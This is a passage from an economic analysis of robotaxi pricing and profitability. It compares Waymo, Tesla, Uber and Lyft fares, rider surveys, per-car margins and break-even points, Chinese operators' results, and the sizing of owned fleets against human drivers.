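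The winter round ran from Thanksgiving to New Year's Day, when fewer people commute and more go to parties and airports, so its fares may not be typical of the rest of the year. A few expensive rides also pull up the averages. According to Obi (2026), the median fares were $17.25 for Waymo, $14.94 for Uber, $12.99 for Lyft and $7.39 for Tesla.

Consumer Reports found that Uber and Lyft sell nearly identical rides at a wide range of prices, according to CBS News' *Traffic, distance and algorithms*, so no single figure describes an Uber fare very well. Thousands of simulated quotes will average out random differences, but if the price depends on who is asking, a simulated customer may see different fares from a real one.

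Tesla's average fare of $8.17 is about half of what Gridwise's drivers gross on a typical trip, but it is hard to treat as the price of a driverless ride because Tesla's San Francisco cars still had an employee on board. Axios thinks Tesla is probably subsidising the rides to attract customers, as Uber and Lyft once did. Tesla's fares hardly changed with demand in the winter, but by spring the daily average ranged from about $8 to over $14, so the company may already be moving away from introductory prices.

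A ride with Amazon's Zoox could cost more than an Uber once the free period ends, according to Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026).

### Waiting, distance and tips

Riders also wait longer for some services than for others. In the winter round, the average wait was 3.2 minutes for Uber, 5.1 for Lyft, 5.7 for Waymo and 15.3 for Tesla, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*. Waymo had roughly 1,000 cars in the area and Tesla about 156. Since pickup distance falls with the square root of the number of cars, Tesla's waits should have been about 2.5 times as long as Waymo's, and they were 2.7 times as long. The close match must be partly luck, because the two companies don't cover the same streets or keep the same share of cars free, but it suggests that Tesla's long waits came mainly from its small fleet.

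Choosing Tesla over Uber saved $9.30 but added 12 minutes of waiting. That trade is worthwhile for anyone who values their waiting time at less than about $46 an hour, which includes most people, at least when they aren't running late.

Waymo cost $2.22 more than Uber and took about two and a half minutes longer to arrive. Anyone who saw both offers and still chose Waymo must have valued something else about the ride.

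The premium also depends on the length and time of the trip. Molla reports in *Tesla’s Robotaxi is way cheaper than Uber, Lyft, or Waymo* that it had almost disappeared on longer winter trips. This would make sense if Waymo charges more to start a trip and less for each mile. A car has to drive about a mile to the pickup however far the passenger is going.

Obi's average may therefore overstate the extra fare a typical Waymo rider pays, since its simulated rides seem to have been shorter than real ones. Tesla's average price of $1.99 per kilometre and average fare of $8.17 imply a ride of about 2.5 miles, though dividing one average by another is crude and probably makes the simulated rides look a little too short. Waymo's passengers in California travelled about four miles per ride in mid-2026.

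The premium was much larger during peak hours, when Waymo charged about $11 more than Lyft and $9.50 more than Uber in spring 2025, according to Molla's *As the race for autonomy heats up*.

Tips narrow the gap, because a quote doesn't include them and a robotaxi has no driver to tip. At the winter average prices, a 13 percent tip to an Uber driver would cancel out Waymo's premium. But Chandar, Gneezy and colleagues (2019), in *The Drivers of Social Preferences*, analysed more than 40 million Uber trips and found that riders tipped on only a little over 15 percent of them, and that nearly 60 percent of riders never tipped. Waymo therefore still cost most riders more than Uber in the winter.

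### Why a robotaxi can cost more than an Uber

An operator with few cars has little reason to charge low fares. Suppose its cars can give 200 rides an hour and 300 people would want one at Uber's price. If it matches that price, 100 people get no ride or wait a long time. If it raises the fare until only 200 people want a ride, it fills the same cars and earns more from each trip. The cost of providing the ride doesn't affect that fare, so a lower cost per mile just increases the operator's profit. Riders benefit only when the operator has enough cars to need more customers.

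This also explains the peak-hour gap. Uber raises its prices when demand is high, which brings out more drivers and limits the price increase. Waymo can raise its prices too, but that doesn't put more cars on the road. Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*, an analysis by a private research firm, argues that Waymo deliberately runs small fleets to serve the busiest and most profitable periods. Waymo's high rate of fulfilled requests is consistent with a small fleet, because people put off by the fare never request a ride.

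Scarcity lets Waymo charge more only if enough people specifically want its rides. When Obi surveyed riders in three cities in 2025, some said they would pay up to $10 more for a Waymo. Their answers didn't commit them to paying, but the fares people accepted that spring also suggest that some riders will pay more.

Privacy is one reason for the preference. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 people who had used robotaxis in Chinese cities. The riders described the car as a semi-private space where they felt less awkward doing personal things than they would with a driver present, although they knew they were on camera. They also liked the consistent driving and the clear routes and prices. They complained about overcautious driving and fixed pickup and drop-off points.

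Novelty and low prices both attracted riders in this group, so robotaxis aren't a premium service everywhere. All 18 interviewees were under 30 and most had ridden only a few times, so the interviews are better evidence of what people like than of how common those preferences are.

Safety from other people is a large part of the appeal of driverless rides for women. The University of Southern California's LABarometer survey questioned 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May 2026. Among women, 21 percent rated driverless rides safe or very safe from harassment and crime, compared with 13 percent for rides with a driver. Men rated the two almost the same, at 25 and 23 percent.

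### The people who don't ride

Few people in Los Angeles have paid a premium for Waymo. In the LABarometer survey, 5 percent of residents had taken a driverless ride in the past year, compared with 28 percent who had used a service like Uber or Lyft. Driverless riders were mostly under 40 and more likely to have a degree, much like Uber's customers.

Limited coverage partly explains the 5 percent figure. Waymo's operating area in Los Angeles was a little over 120 square miles in September 2026, in a county of about 4,000, so most residents can't order one from their front door. Distrust of the driving also plays a part. Only 9 percent of respondents rated driverless cars safe from accidents, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey, against 12 percent for ride-hailing with a driver and 27 percent for private cars. The difference from ride-hailing was small enough to be chance.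 Waymo's crash record is far better than these ratings suggest.

Waymo can charge more than Uber because it needs only the keenest riders to fill its cars. An operator with ten times as many cars would also have to attract people who are indifferent or nervous, at a fare they would accept. Someone who expects the car to crash will want a discount or won't ride at all. So the premium in San Francisco is weak evidence of what a much larger fleet could charge.

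People may be growing more comfortable with robotaxis. In Obi's winter survey of about 2,000 people in California, Nevada, Arizona and Texas, 63 percent were comfortable with autonomous vehicles, up from 35 percent in spring 2025. Nearly half thought such vehicles could become their main ride service, twice the earlier share. The earlier survey covered about 500 riders in three cities, so some of the increase could come from asking different people. Women were still warier than men. Obi reports that 47 percent of women would trust a robotaxi to pick up a child, compared with 57 percent of men.

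### Selling priority to frequent riders

In June 2026 Waymo began selling its most frequent customers an invitation-only subscription called Waymo Premier (Waymo, 2026). It costs $29.99 a month in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and subscribers get priority when the system assigns cars, up to five free cancellations a month, and 10 percent of each fare back as credit (Popa, 2026).

The credit alone pays for the subscription once a rider spends $300 a month, which is about 15 rides at the winter's average fare or 13 at the estimated spring fare. The credit is worth its face value only to someone who keeps riding. Miller (2026), in *Waymo's monthly membership seems like a bad deal*, criticizes the subscription, and for most people that criticism seems right. The subscription makes more sense as a way to charge for priority in the queue, which is valuable only while cars are scarce.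 It also gives heavy riders a reason to open Waymo's app before Uber's.

### What a lower fare would do

Price elasticity of demand measures how strongly people respond to a price:

elasticity = percentage change in rides ÷ percentage change in fare

The result is normally negative, because people ride more when the fare falls, and it is simpler to leave out the minus sign. If the elasticity is below 1, cutting the fare brings in too few extra rides to make up for the lower price, and revenue falls. Above 1, revenue rises. For a large cut, the sum needs a version that works at any size:

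new rides = old rides × (old fare ÷ new fare)^elasticity

Estimates of how much ride-hailing demand responds to price vary widely. Cohen, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*, studied Uber's surge pricing in four American cities. Because Uber rounded its surge multiplier, people in almost identical conditions sometimes saw different prices, and the researchers compared their booking rates. They estimated a price elasticity of demand between 0.4 and 0.6, meaning that a 10% price increase reduced bookings by about 4% to 6%.

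*The Demand for Mobility* (Christensen and Osman, 2023) describes an experiment with Uber in Egypt that gave randomly chosen riders large discounts for three months. Riders who paid half price used Uber more than four times as much, which implies an elasticity of at least 2.

The table cuts Waymo's winter fare by 30 percent, starting from 1,000 rides.

| | Fare | Rides | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
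| Before the cut | $19.69 | 1,000 | $19,690 |
| After, elasticity 0.5 | $13.78 | 1,195 | $16,470 |
| After, elasticity 2 | $13.78 | 2,041 | $28,130 |

Under the American estimate, the fare cut increases rides by 20 percent but reduces revenue by 16 percent. Under the Egyptian estimate, rides double and revenue rises by 43 percent.

San Francisco's elasticity is probably between the two. The surge study covered people who already had the app open and faced a price that might change in ten minutes, so it didn't capture the effect of people selling a car or changing a routine after a year of cheap rides. The Egyptian riders had three months to adjust, but they live in a poorer country where an ordinary Uber fare is a larger share of a day's pay. Waymo's elasticity would also be higher if it cut prices alone than if Uber matched the cut, because it would gain rides from Uber as well as new ones.

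A fare cut can raise revenue and still reduce profit, because the extra rides cost money. In the worked example, the 8.2 miles that a Jaguar drives for each ride cost $13.30, so the reduced fare leaves a margin of 48 cents per ride. Even with an elasticity of 2, the total margin would fall from about $6,400 to about $1,000. With the Ojai at its guessed price, it would fall from about $10,200 to $8,700. These estimates are too pessimistic if the extra rides fill idle hours, since part of the cost is interest and depot space that the operator pays for anyway. But doubling the rides at rush hour would take roughly twice as many cars, which Waymo doesn't have yet. Charging more than Uber looks sensible at Waymo's present costs.

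### What people do after a robotaxi ride

Even without lower fares, some people may use ride-hailing more often because they like robotaxis. This is hard to test by comparing robotaxi riders with everyone else, because people who try robotaxis tend to travel a lot already.

Shen, Liang and colleagues got around part of this problem in *Beyond Automation*. In May 2022 a large Asian ride-hailing platform added robotaxis in one district of a major Chinese city, at about the same price as its ordinary cars. Riders could ask for an ordinary car, a robotaxi or both. When someone asked for both, the platform's matching system chose the car without considering the rider's history or preferences. Two people could make the same request, and only one of them would get a robotaxi because it happened to be free nearby.

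The researchers compared 5,813 riders who got at least one robotaxi with 9,407 who asked for one but never got it. They tracked both groups for four months before the launch and four months after, and calculated

effect = (change in weekly rides, robotaxi group) − (change in weekly rides, other group)

Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything common to both groups, such as a holiday or bad weather. The method works only if the groups' ride counts would have followed parallel paths without the launch, as they did before it.

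| Rides counted | Effect per person per week |
|---|---|
| All rides | +0.175 (23.2%) |
| Ordinary rides, where the rider didn't ask for a robotaxi | +0.071 (10.2%) |
| All rides inside the robotaxi district | +0.209 |
| All rides elsewhere | −0.033 |

The percentages sound large because these people rode less than once a week. An extra 0.175 rides a week is about one more ride every six weeks.

Outside the district, the robotaxi group used the platform slightly less than before. The fall came from people who also ordered through Gaode, a Chinese map app that sends a request to many ride-hailing companies at once. They took 0.143 fewer rides a week outside the district, while ridership hardly changed among people who used only the platform's own app. Shen and colleagues suggest that once people had tried a robotaxi, the platform felt worse in places where they couldn't get one. A company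 that adds robotaxis district by district may therefore lose some rides elsewhere, though in this case the loss was much smaller than the gain inside the district.

The 10.2 percent rise in ordinary rides doesn't show that human drivers got 10 percent more work, because the count leaves out trips where the rider asked for both kinds of car and a human driver turned up. The rise also depends on the comparison group. When the researchers compared the robotaxi group with similar people who had never asked for a robotaxi, the rise across all areas shrank to 0.017 rides a week, which could easily be chance. The rise inside the district held up, at 0.061 rides a week.

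The 23.2 percent rise in all rides is better supported, but it may partly reflect who gets a robotaxi. People who request more rides have more chances of getting one, so the robotaxi group probably includes more people whose travel was already increasing. The researchers partly addressed this by matching 4,433 robotaxi riders with people who had similar ride histories and had requested a robotaxi in the same week. The effect was larger in that test, at 0.250 rides a week.

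The study also doesn't settle how much of the increase is market expansion. Its ride data came from only one platform, and some of the extra rides must have come from competitors. People who seemed to use no other service also rode more, on more days and from more places, which suggests that part of the growth was new demand. But the researchers could check for only one rival app, so some of these people may have been using others. There were also few robotaxis, and four months is a short time for a new habit to form.

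### Early Waymo riders in America

YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) reached a similar number with American data, but by a much weaker method. It used emailed receipts to follow established Uber riders in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix, and compared 268 who first used Waymo's own app in the second half of 2025 with 9,493 who never did. It counted their rides on Uber, Lyft and Waymo in the first half of 2025 and again in the first half of 2026.

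| Average per rider, January–June | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo adopters, all rides | 22.8 | 25.3 | +11.0% |
| Other Uber riders, all rides | 12.9 | 11.4 | −11.6% |

Adopters took 25 rides in 2026, about 25 percent more than the roughly 20 they would have taken if their rides had fallen as fast as everyone else's. That is close to Shen's 23.2 percent.

The match is probably a coincidence, because people weren't randomly assigned to use Waymo. Those who chose it were already taking 72 percent more Uber trips than the others. Someone who sells their car or moves to a livelier neighbourhood in the autumn of 2025 is likely to try Waymo and to take more rides of every kind the following spring. The comparison would then wrongly attribute the extra rides to Waymo. YipitData itself describes the results as associations. It also couldn't count Waymo rides that Uber billed, and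 268 people is a small sample for judging a market.

Uber trips fell by 13.8 percent among the adopters and 13.2 percent among the others, so there is no sign that Waymo took rides from Uber in particular. Part of both declines probably comes from how YipitData chose its riders, since people picked because they use Uber will tend to use it less a year later as some move or lose interest. Waymo could still have replaced a small number of Uber rides. If it had caused each adopter to take one fewer Uber ride over six months, the adopters' Uber trips would have fallen by about 5 percentage points more, and a difference of that size could be chance in a group of 268.

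Subscribers to Waymo's plan need to take 13 to 15 Waymo rides a month to earn back the fee in credit. The adopters took 25 rides in six months, or about four a month, across all three services. Even these unusually keen customers would mostly lose money on the subscription, unless they highly valued getting the next available car.

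## When an operator makes a profit

Waymo's fares in California probably more than cover the cost of its cars there, and three Chinese companies have announced that their cars break even in certain cities. Yet Pony.ai, WeRide and the Alphabet division that contains Waymo all reported large losses for the third quarter of 2026, because the cars account for only part of each company's spending.

An operator has to pass three tests in turn. A car covers its own costs when

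rides per day × fare > miles per day × cost per vehicle-mile

A car's daily margin is its daily revenue minus its costs. A company that announces break-even "unit economics" usually means only that its cars' revenue covers those costs.

A city covers its costs when

number of cars × daily margin × 365 > local costs per year

Local costs include mapping the streets, getting permits, paying local managers, and renting depot space that the fleet hasn't grown into yet.

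The company as a whole makes a profit when

what all its cities have left over > research + head office + (r × K)

K is the money investors have put in, and r is the yearly return they could have earned elsewhere at similar risk. The worked example already includes 8 percent interest on each car, so K excludes the money spent on cars.

### What the example car earns

Waymo's California cars averaged about 21 rides and 170 miles a day in the third quarter of 2026. om.co gives a fare of roughly $18 a trip across all of Waymo's cities in early 2026. Dividing om.co's annual revenue figure of just over $350 million by its figure of about 57,100 rides a day gives a similar result, about $17 a ride. Obi's winter average of $19.69 was higher, but it came from quotes in the San Francisco area only.

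| Jaguar, per day | Dollars |
|---|---|
| 21 rides at $18 | 378 |
| Car price and financing | −139 |
| Energy, maintenance and cleaning | −60 |
| Depot, insurance, connectivity and remote assistance | −78 |
| Daily margin | 101 |

That is about $37,000 a year, or 27 percent of fares. The example leaves out card fees, refunds, customer support and local taxes on rides. If these came to 5 percent of fares, the margin would fall to $82 a day.

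The number of rides the Jaguar needs to break even depends on what it does between them. If it keeps cruising, so that it drives 170 miles a day however few rides it gives, its costs stay at $277 a day and it needs 15.4 rides. If it parks instead, its mileage falls along with its rides and it wears out more slowly, so it needs only about 12. Waymo's cars drive many miles while waiting for rides, so the higher number is probably closer to the truth.

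Payback time is the price of the car divided by its annual revenue minus running costs. The Jaguar brings in $378 a day and costs $138 a day to run, excluding its price and interest. It therefore earns back its $175,000 price in two years, half the working life in the example.

The next table changes one thing at a time. In the rows for the empty share, the car always gives 21 rides, and only the distance it drives to give them changes.

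| Change | Daily margin | Break-even rides per day | Payback, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $101 | 15.4 | 2.0 |
| Fare of $19.69 (Obi, winter) | $136 | 14.1 | 1.7 |
| Fare of $14 | $17 | 19.8 | 3.1 |
| Car price of $75,000 (Ojai, a guess) | $181 | 11.0 | 0.9 |
| Car price of $29,990 (the Cybercab's) | $216 | 9.0 | 0.3 |
| Empty share of 41% | $119 | 14.4 | 2.0 |
| Empty share of 55% | $75 | 16.8 | 2.0 |

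The fare affects profit most. A 10 percent cut in the fare lowers the daily margin by $38, while a 10 percent cut in the price of the car raises it by $14. The Jaguar loses money when the fare is below $13.20 a ride.

Extra empty driving cuts the margin by more than the table shows if it takes up time that the car would otherwise have spent on passengers. In the table, the car still gives 21 rides. A car that drives 170 miles a day with 55 percent of them empty gives 18 rides, and its margin drops to $47.

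Insurance is still the least certain cost. Pony.ai reports in its third-quarter results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), that it pays about 40 percent as much to insure one of its newest robotaxis as it would cost to insure a taxi with a driver, down from about 50 percent in 2025. If an American insurer gave Waymo the same discount from Uber's rate, the Jaguar's insurance would cost 29 cents a mile instead of 15, and its margin would be $77.

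### From one car to a city

A hundred Jaguars with this margin would bring in $3.7 million a year before local costs. If those costs were $10 million, an illustrative figure, an operator would need about 270 Jaguars or 150 Ojais in the city to cover them. In September 2026, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Austin each had more than 270 Waymo cars, while Dallas and Nashville had around 100 each.

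Cars in new cities seem to get busy quickly. According to om.co, Austin accounted for about 8 percent of Waymo's rides in late 2025 with 200 cars, and Atlanta for about 4 percent with 100. That is roughly 23 rides per car per day in each city, as many as in California, although the percentages are rounded and Uber takes a share of the fares in both cities. So a new city may pass the car test within months but still fail the city test for years because it has too few cars.

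Adding cars helps only up to a point. Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business news site, suggests watching how many extra rides each extra car brings, because later cars increasingly take rides from those already there. The average number of rides per car can hide this. If 1,000 cars give 21,000 rides a day and another 100 raise the total to 22,200, the average falls only from 21 to about 20. But each new car has added only 12 rides a day, fewer than a Jaguar needs to break even when it cruises between passengers.

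The turning point differs between cities because it depends on where people live and work, on fares, and on how sharp the peaks in demand are. In Pony.ai's *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), chief technology officer Tiancheng Lou described the opposite mistake, which is opening new areas without adding cars. This thins out the fleet, so he said the operating area could not grow much faster than the number of cars.

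### What Waymo's owner reports

Alphabet doesn't publish separate accounts for Waymo but includes it in Other Bets, a group of smaller businesses that also sells internet services. In the third quarter of 2026, Other Bets had revenue of $372 million, up 8 percent on a year earlier, and an operating loss of $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*).

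Waymo's share of that revenue can be estimated from its number of rides. Herger guessed that Waymo gives about 4 million rides a month nationally, starting from 1.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area alone. The national figure looks too high, since state filings give about 1.36 million a month for all of California. If Waymo's cars elsewhere are as busy as those in California, the national total is about 2.5 million a month. At $18 each, those rides bring in about $130 million a quarter, a little over a third of the division's revenue. The division's revenue grew by only 8 percent while Waymo was growing much faster, so the division's other revenue must have shrunk.

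Nobody outside Alphabet can split the division's loss by business in the same way. Waymo is the dominant business, according to om.co, and probably accounts for most of the loss. The loss varies from quarter to quarter: om.co puts it at $3.6 billion for the last quarter of 2025, while the latest rate is about $8.2 billion a year.

If all of Waymo's 4,000 or so cars earned the example Jaguar's margin, they would earn about $150 million a year. The 20,000 cars that Waymo plans to have by the end of 2027 would earn about $1.3 billion if they were all Ojais at the guessed price, still charging $18 and giving 21 rides. To cover the division's whole loss, Waymo would need about 124,000 more such cars, or 62,000 if it accounted for only half the loss. These fleet sizes are probably too high, because some of the spending goes on launching new cities and would stop if Waymo stopped growing. But Waymo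 would need more cars if fares fell in a market with many times as many robotaxis.

Investors have been willing to fund Waymo while it waits to make a profit. In February 2026 it raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, or about $31 million for every car it now has on the road. Alphabet put in $13 billion of that, so outsiders invested only $3 billion at that valuation. In October Waymo took out its first loan, $5 billion from lenders including PIMCO, Blackstone and Sixth Street. The loan alone would buy the 16,000 cars Waymo needs to reach its target, even at the Jaguar's price.

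An 8 percent return on the $16 billion would be about $1.3 billion a year, which would use up the entire margin on 20,000 Ojais before Waymo had paid for any research. By om.co's rough model, Waymo would need about 4 million rides a week at $20 each to justify its full valuation of $126 billion, even at 30 times its yearly revenue. Uber trades at three or four times its revenue. Investors who accept these figures are betting that Waymo will be far larger and will keep a much bigger share of each fare than Uber does.

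### Break-even in Wuhan, Guangzhou and Shenzhen

Chinese operators have said more about profit per car. In May 2024 Baidu forecast that its service would break even per car by the end of that year and make a profit in 2025, according to TechNode's *Baidu expects robotaxi unit to break even by 2024 profit by 2025* (2024). Baidu later said it had broken even per car in Wuhan, where it ran more than 1,000 cars, according to a CNBC report reposted by Climateer Investing (2025). Pony.ai and WeRide have since made similar announcements.

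| | Baidu, Wuhan | Pony.ai, Guangzhou | Pony.ai, Shenzhen | WeRide, Guangzhou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even date | Late 2024 | November 2025 | February 2026 | Announced November 2026 |
| Rides per car per day | | 23 | 23 | 21, across China |
| Fares per car per day | | 299 yuan ($45) | 338 yuan ($50) | |

Baidu counted only direct operating costs, according to Huxiu, and not all companies define these the same way. Pony.ai is more open about what it counts. In Liu's *财报横评丨Robotaxi盈利拐点初现？* (2026), its finance chief lists seven costs: depreciation, which is about half of the total, charging, pay for remote and ground staff, cleaning and maintenance, insurance, parking, and mobile data. Huxiu's *小马智行* (2026) points out that the list leaves out head-office research, starting up in new cities, and expansion abroad.

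Pony.ai assumes that a car lasts six years. If total costs in Guangzhou were close to 299 yuan a day, depreciation made up about 150 yuan of that, which over six years would pay for a car worth roughly 330,000 yuan ($49,000). If the car lasted only four years, as in the worked example, depreciation would rise to about 225 yuan a day and the car would lose 75 yuan a day. The announcement therefore depends on the cars lasting, and at the time none of this model had been in service for a month. The Guangzhou revenue was also an average over only the two weeks after the launch, when curiosity may have increased demand. The Shenzhen result three months later is better evidence, because revenue per car was higher there and the novelty had more time to wear off.

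Wuhan was the only city that Baidu had named as breaking even. In late March 2026 some of Baidu's cars there stopped abnormally, and the company suspended paid rides across the city. In November it was still testing in one district to prepare for a phased return. Regulators also ordered safety checks across the industry, which slowed other companies' expansion.

Baidu has pointed instead to Shenzhen, where its driverless orders rose by about 170 percent in a single quarter. It didn't say how many cars it had there or how many rides each one gave, so the rise could come from busier cars, which would help profits, or from a bigger fleet, which might not. Yang (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, reports that Apollo Go's cars drove about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) worldwide in the third quarter. That is less than two thirds of the distance Waymo's cars drove in California alone.

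### Why a Chinese break-even does not travel

A Pony.ai car in Guangzhou earned about $1.94 a ride, roughly a ninth of Waymo's average fare. At that price, even the Cybercab, the cheapest car in the worked example, would need 78 rides a day to break even. Pony.ai could break even because its costs were also low. Excluding the car itself, they were at most about $22 a day, compared with $138 for the example Jaguar, whose depot space alone costs $34.

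Cars are also cheaper in China. Baidu's current model, the RT6, cost 204,600 yuan when the company presented it in 2024, about $30,500 at the 2026 exchange rate and 60 percent less than its predecessor. Low wages reduce the cost of cleaners, mechanics and remote staff, but they also hold down the fares of human drivers, which limit what a robotaxi can charge. Removing the driver therefore saves less in Wuhan than in San Francisco, which leaves less money for hardware, and a Jaguar could not pay for itself in either Chinese city.

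Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told investors in August 2025 that the company had reached positive unit economics in places with much lower fares than the big foreign markets, according to MarketBeat's *Baidu Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Halton Niu, who runs Apollo Go's business abroad, told CNBC that, based on its results in one second-tier Chinese city, "we can generate profits in lots of cities across the world".

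The arithmetic partly supports him, because fares rise more than costs when a cheap car moves to a rich city. A car at the RT6's price, with the American running costs in the worked example, would cost about $162 a day. At 21 rides a day, that is $7.70 a ride, well under what people pay in San Francisco.

But a higher fare doesn't guarantee 21 rides a day. A service in Wuhan operates in a dense city and is allowed to cover large parts of it. A newcomer elsewhere starts with a handful of test cars and has to get its permits step by step while paying for a depot and local staff. Baidu counted 30 cities by October 2026, at very different stages. It was still testing in London, while in Dubai it was selling driverless rides and had doubled its fleet. Huxiu suggests judging the company by how much less time and money each new city takes to break even, but Baidu has not published those figures.

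### Letting someone else own the car

Some operators avoid much of the problem by selling the cars. Pony.ai supplies robotaxis to local fleet companies and ride-hailing platforms, which pay for the vehicles and depots. It then earns licence fees or a share of the fares. WeRide sells cars to its partners and takes a share of the revenue from each car's mileage for about six years. Its finance chief says the business abroad is already profitable for both the company and its partners. More than 90 percent of WeRide's robotaxi revenue in the third quarter came from abroad, so its break-even in Guangzhou applies to a small part of its robotaxi business.

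This makes a company's revenue harder to interpret. Pony.ai's robotaxi revenue grew by 165 percent in a year to 119 million yuan, but that includes cars sold to partners. In the first nine months of 2026, its product sales grew almost twice as fast as its service sales. A partner buys each car only once, and if the car gets too few riders, the partner won't order more and licence fees will also be lower than expected.

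Liu reports that Uber and other partners have committed to deploy more than 4,000 of Pony.ai's robotaxis, but Pony.ai says in its own results that the agreements for these vehicles are still being negotiated.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Alphabet's Other Bets | Pony.ai | WeRide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $372 million | $45 million | $48 million |
| Research spending | | $60 million | $69 million |
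| Loss | $2.05 billion (operating) | $69 million (operating) | $46 million (net) |
| Robotaxis | about 4,000 (Waymo) | 2,768 | over 2,300 |

Both Chinese companies spent more on research than they took in from all their businesses, including driverless trucks at Pony.ai and driver-assistance software at WeRide. Pony.ai also reported a much larger net loss of 914 million yuan, or about $136 million. Most of the loss came from a fall in the value of shares and other securities it holds, according to 每日经济新闻's *小马智行三季度Robotaxi收入占比首度逼近四成，经营杠杆效应逐步显现* (2026), so it is a poor measure of the robotaxi business.

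Pony.ai's finance chief has estimated that the company needs 40,000 to 50,000 cars before it brings in more cash than it spends. It used $78 million in the third quarter, or about $313 million a year at that rate. To cover that, each of those cars would have to bring in $17 to $21 a day beyond its own costs, which is between a third and a half of what one of its cars now takes in fares. That is ambitious for cars that only recently began to break even, unless fares rise or the cars get much cheaper. WeRide hopes for at least one quarter of positive cash flow in 2028 and a full year at break-even in 2029, and says its cash will last more than four years.

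Tesla is trying another version of the same idea by selling the Cybercab to customers, who carry the cost of the car. At Tesla's winter average of $8.17 a ride, 21 rides a day would bring in $172. The example Cybercab costs $151 a day and the subscription another $10, so an owner would clear about $10 a day before Tesla took any share of the fares. Tesla's rides are shorter than Waymo's, so the car would cost less to run than in this example. But most of the early risk moves to the buyer, while Tesla gets $29,990 immediately. Tesla has earned very little from rides so far. Paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles by July 2026, which would have brought in about $8 million at its San Francisco winter price per mile.

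Zoox has no margin to examine yet. It began by offering free rides, which can't cover the cost of even a cheap car. Its owner, Amazon, can afford the free rides and Zoox's other costs for a long time.

### A few large operators, or a price war

A bigger company can spread its research costs over more rides. Suppose research and head office cost $4 billion a year, roughly half of Other Bets' annualized losses.

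| Rides per year | Comparable to | Research and head office, per ride |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | Waymo now | $133 |
| 153 million | 20,000 cars as busy as Waymo's in California | $26 |
| 1.05 billion | Lyft now | $3.80 |

No small operator could recover that much money from passengers. Bigger fleets also have shorter pickups and encounter rare faults sooner. James Peng, Pony.ai's chief executive, argued in 2025 that newcomers also face a slow permit process, which they can't speed up by spending more. His company benefits if investors believe this, but GM's failure with Cruise is consistent with his argument. If most challengers fail too, each country could be left with one or two companies, free to charge enough to recover their research costs.

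But large fixed costs don't protect a company from a rival that has already paid its own. Once the software exists, each operator is better off giving a ride at any fare above what that ride adds to its costs. For the Jaguar, wear, electricity and maintenance over about eight miles come to $7.60 a ride, or $13.20 once the depot, insurance and other costs are included. For the Ojai, the figures are $4.30 and $9.40. Two companies with idle cars on the same streets could push fares down towards the lower figure for a while. Over several years they would stop replacing cars that didn't pay for themselves, and fares would climb back to around $9 or $13, which doesn't include any research costs.

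San Francisco is far from this point, since Waymo can still charge more than Uber. Competition is more intense in China, where Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide operate in some of the same cities and seek the same foreign partners. Platforms such as Uber also have no reason to rely on a single supplier of driverless cars. Huxiu expects orders to go to whichever company offers partners busier cars and lower support costs, which will reduce the fees meant to pay for the software.

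Ride-hailing is a discouraging precedent, since Uber makes only about 34 cents a trip even though two companies dominate the market. But robotaxi companies may do better, because a driverless car is far harder to copy than Uber's software was.

Even without robotaxi rivals, a robotaxi company would have to compete with human drivers. If it matched Uber's winter average fare of $17.47, it would have about $8 left from each Ojai ride after the vehicle's costs. It would then need about 500 million rides a year, nearly half as many as Lyft gives now, to cover $4 billion a year, and more to cover local costs or provide a return for investors.

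## Owned fleets against driver platforms

A robotaxi company keeps paying for its cars when demand is low, while a driver platform pays only when there is a passenger. In the worked example, a Jaguar costs its owner about $203 a day before it moves, of which $139 is for the car and its financing and $64 is for the depot, insurance and data. Uber pays nothing for a driver who isn't working. On the road, however, the Jaguar costs less per hour. At about 11 miles an hour, its energy, maintenance, cleaning and remote assistance cost roughly $4.70 an hour, compared with about $32 for a driver's gross pay and the platform's insurance.

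In the worked example, a Jaguar has fixed costs of about $203 a day, made up of $139 for the car and its financing and $64 for the depot, insurance and data. An Uber driver who isn't working costs Uber nothing. But at about 11 miles an hour, the Jaguar's energy, maintenance, cleaning and remote assistance cost roughly $4.70 per hour of driving, while a driver's gross pay and the platform's insurance come to about $32.

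### How many cars to own

Suppose a company can serve each ride with its own robotaxi or a human driver, and wants to serve everyone as cheaply as possible. A robotaxi costs F dollars every hour, whether or not it is busy, while a human driver costs h dollars per hour worked.

One more car adds F to the bill in every hour. It saves h only in the hours when demand exceeds the existing fleet, because only then does it replace a driver. The company should therefore keep adding cars until

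share of hours in which demand exceeds the fleet = F ÷ h

Suppose, for illustration, that a robotaxi costs $12 for every hour of the day and a human driver costs $30 for every hour worked. The next robotaxi is then worth buying only if it would replace a driver for more than 40 percent of the day, or 9.6 hours.

The hypothetical city from the discussion of idle hours needs 100 cars during six busy hours each day, 60 during ten ordinary hours and 15 during eight night hours. The table compares fleets of different sizes in that city, with human drivers covering the demand the fleet can't meet.

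| Robotaxis owned | Cost of robotaxis per day | Hours worked by drivers | Cost of drivers per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 1,320 | $39,600 | $39,600 |
| 15 | $4,320 | 960 | $28,800 | $33,120 |
| 60 | $17,280 | 240 | $7,200 | $24,480 |
| 100 | $28,800 | 0 | $0 | $28,800 |

The 60th robotaxi has work for 16 hours a day, but the 61st has work for only six, so the company should stop at 60. Human drivers then do 18 percent of the work, all of it at rush hour. Replacing them with 40 more robotaxis would raise the total cost by $4,320 a day, because those cars would stand idle for 18 hours a day.

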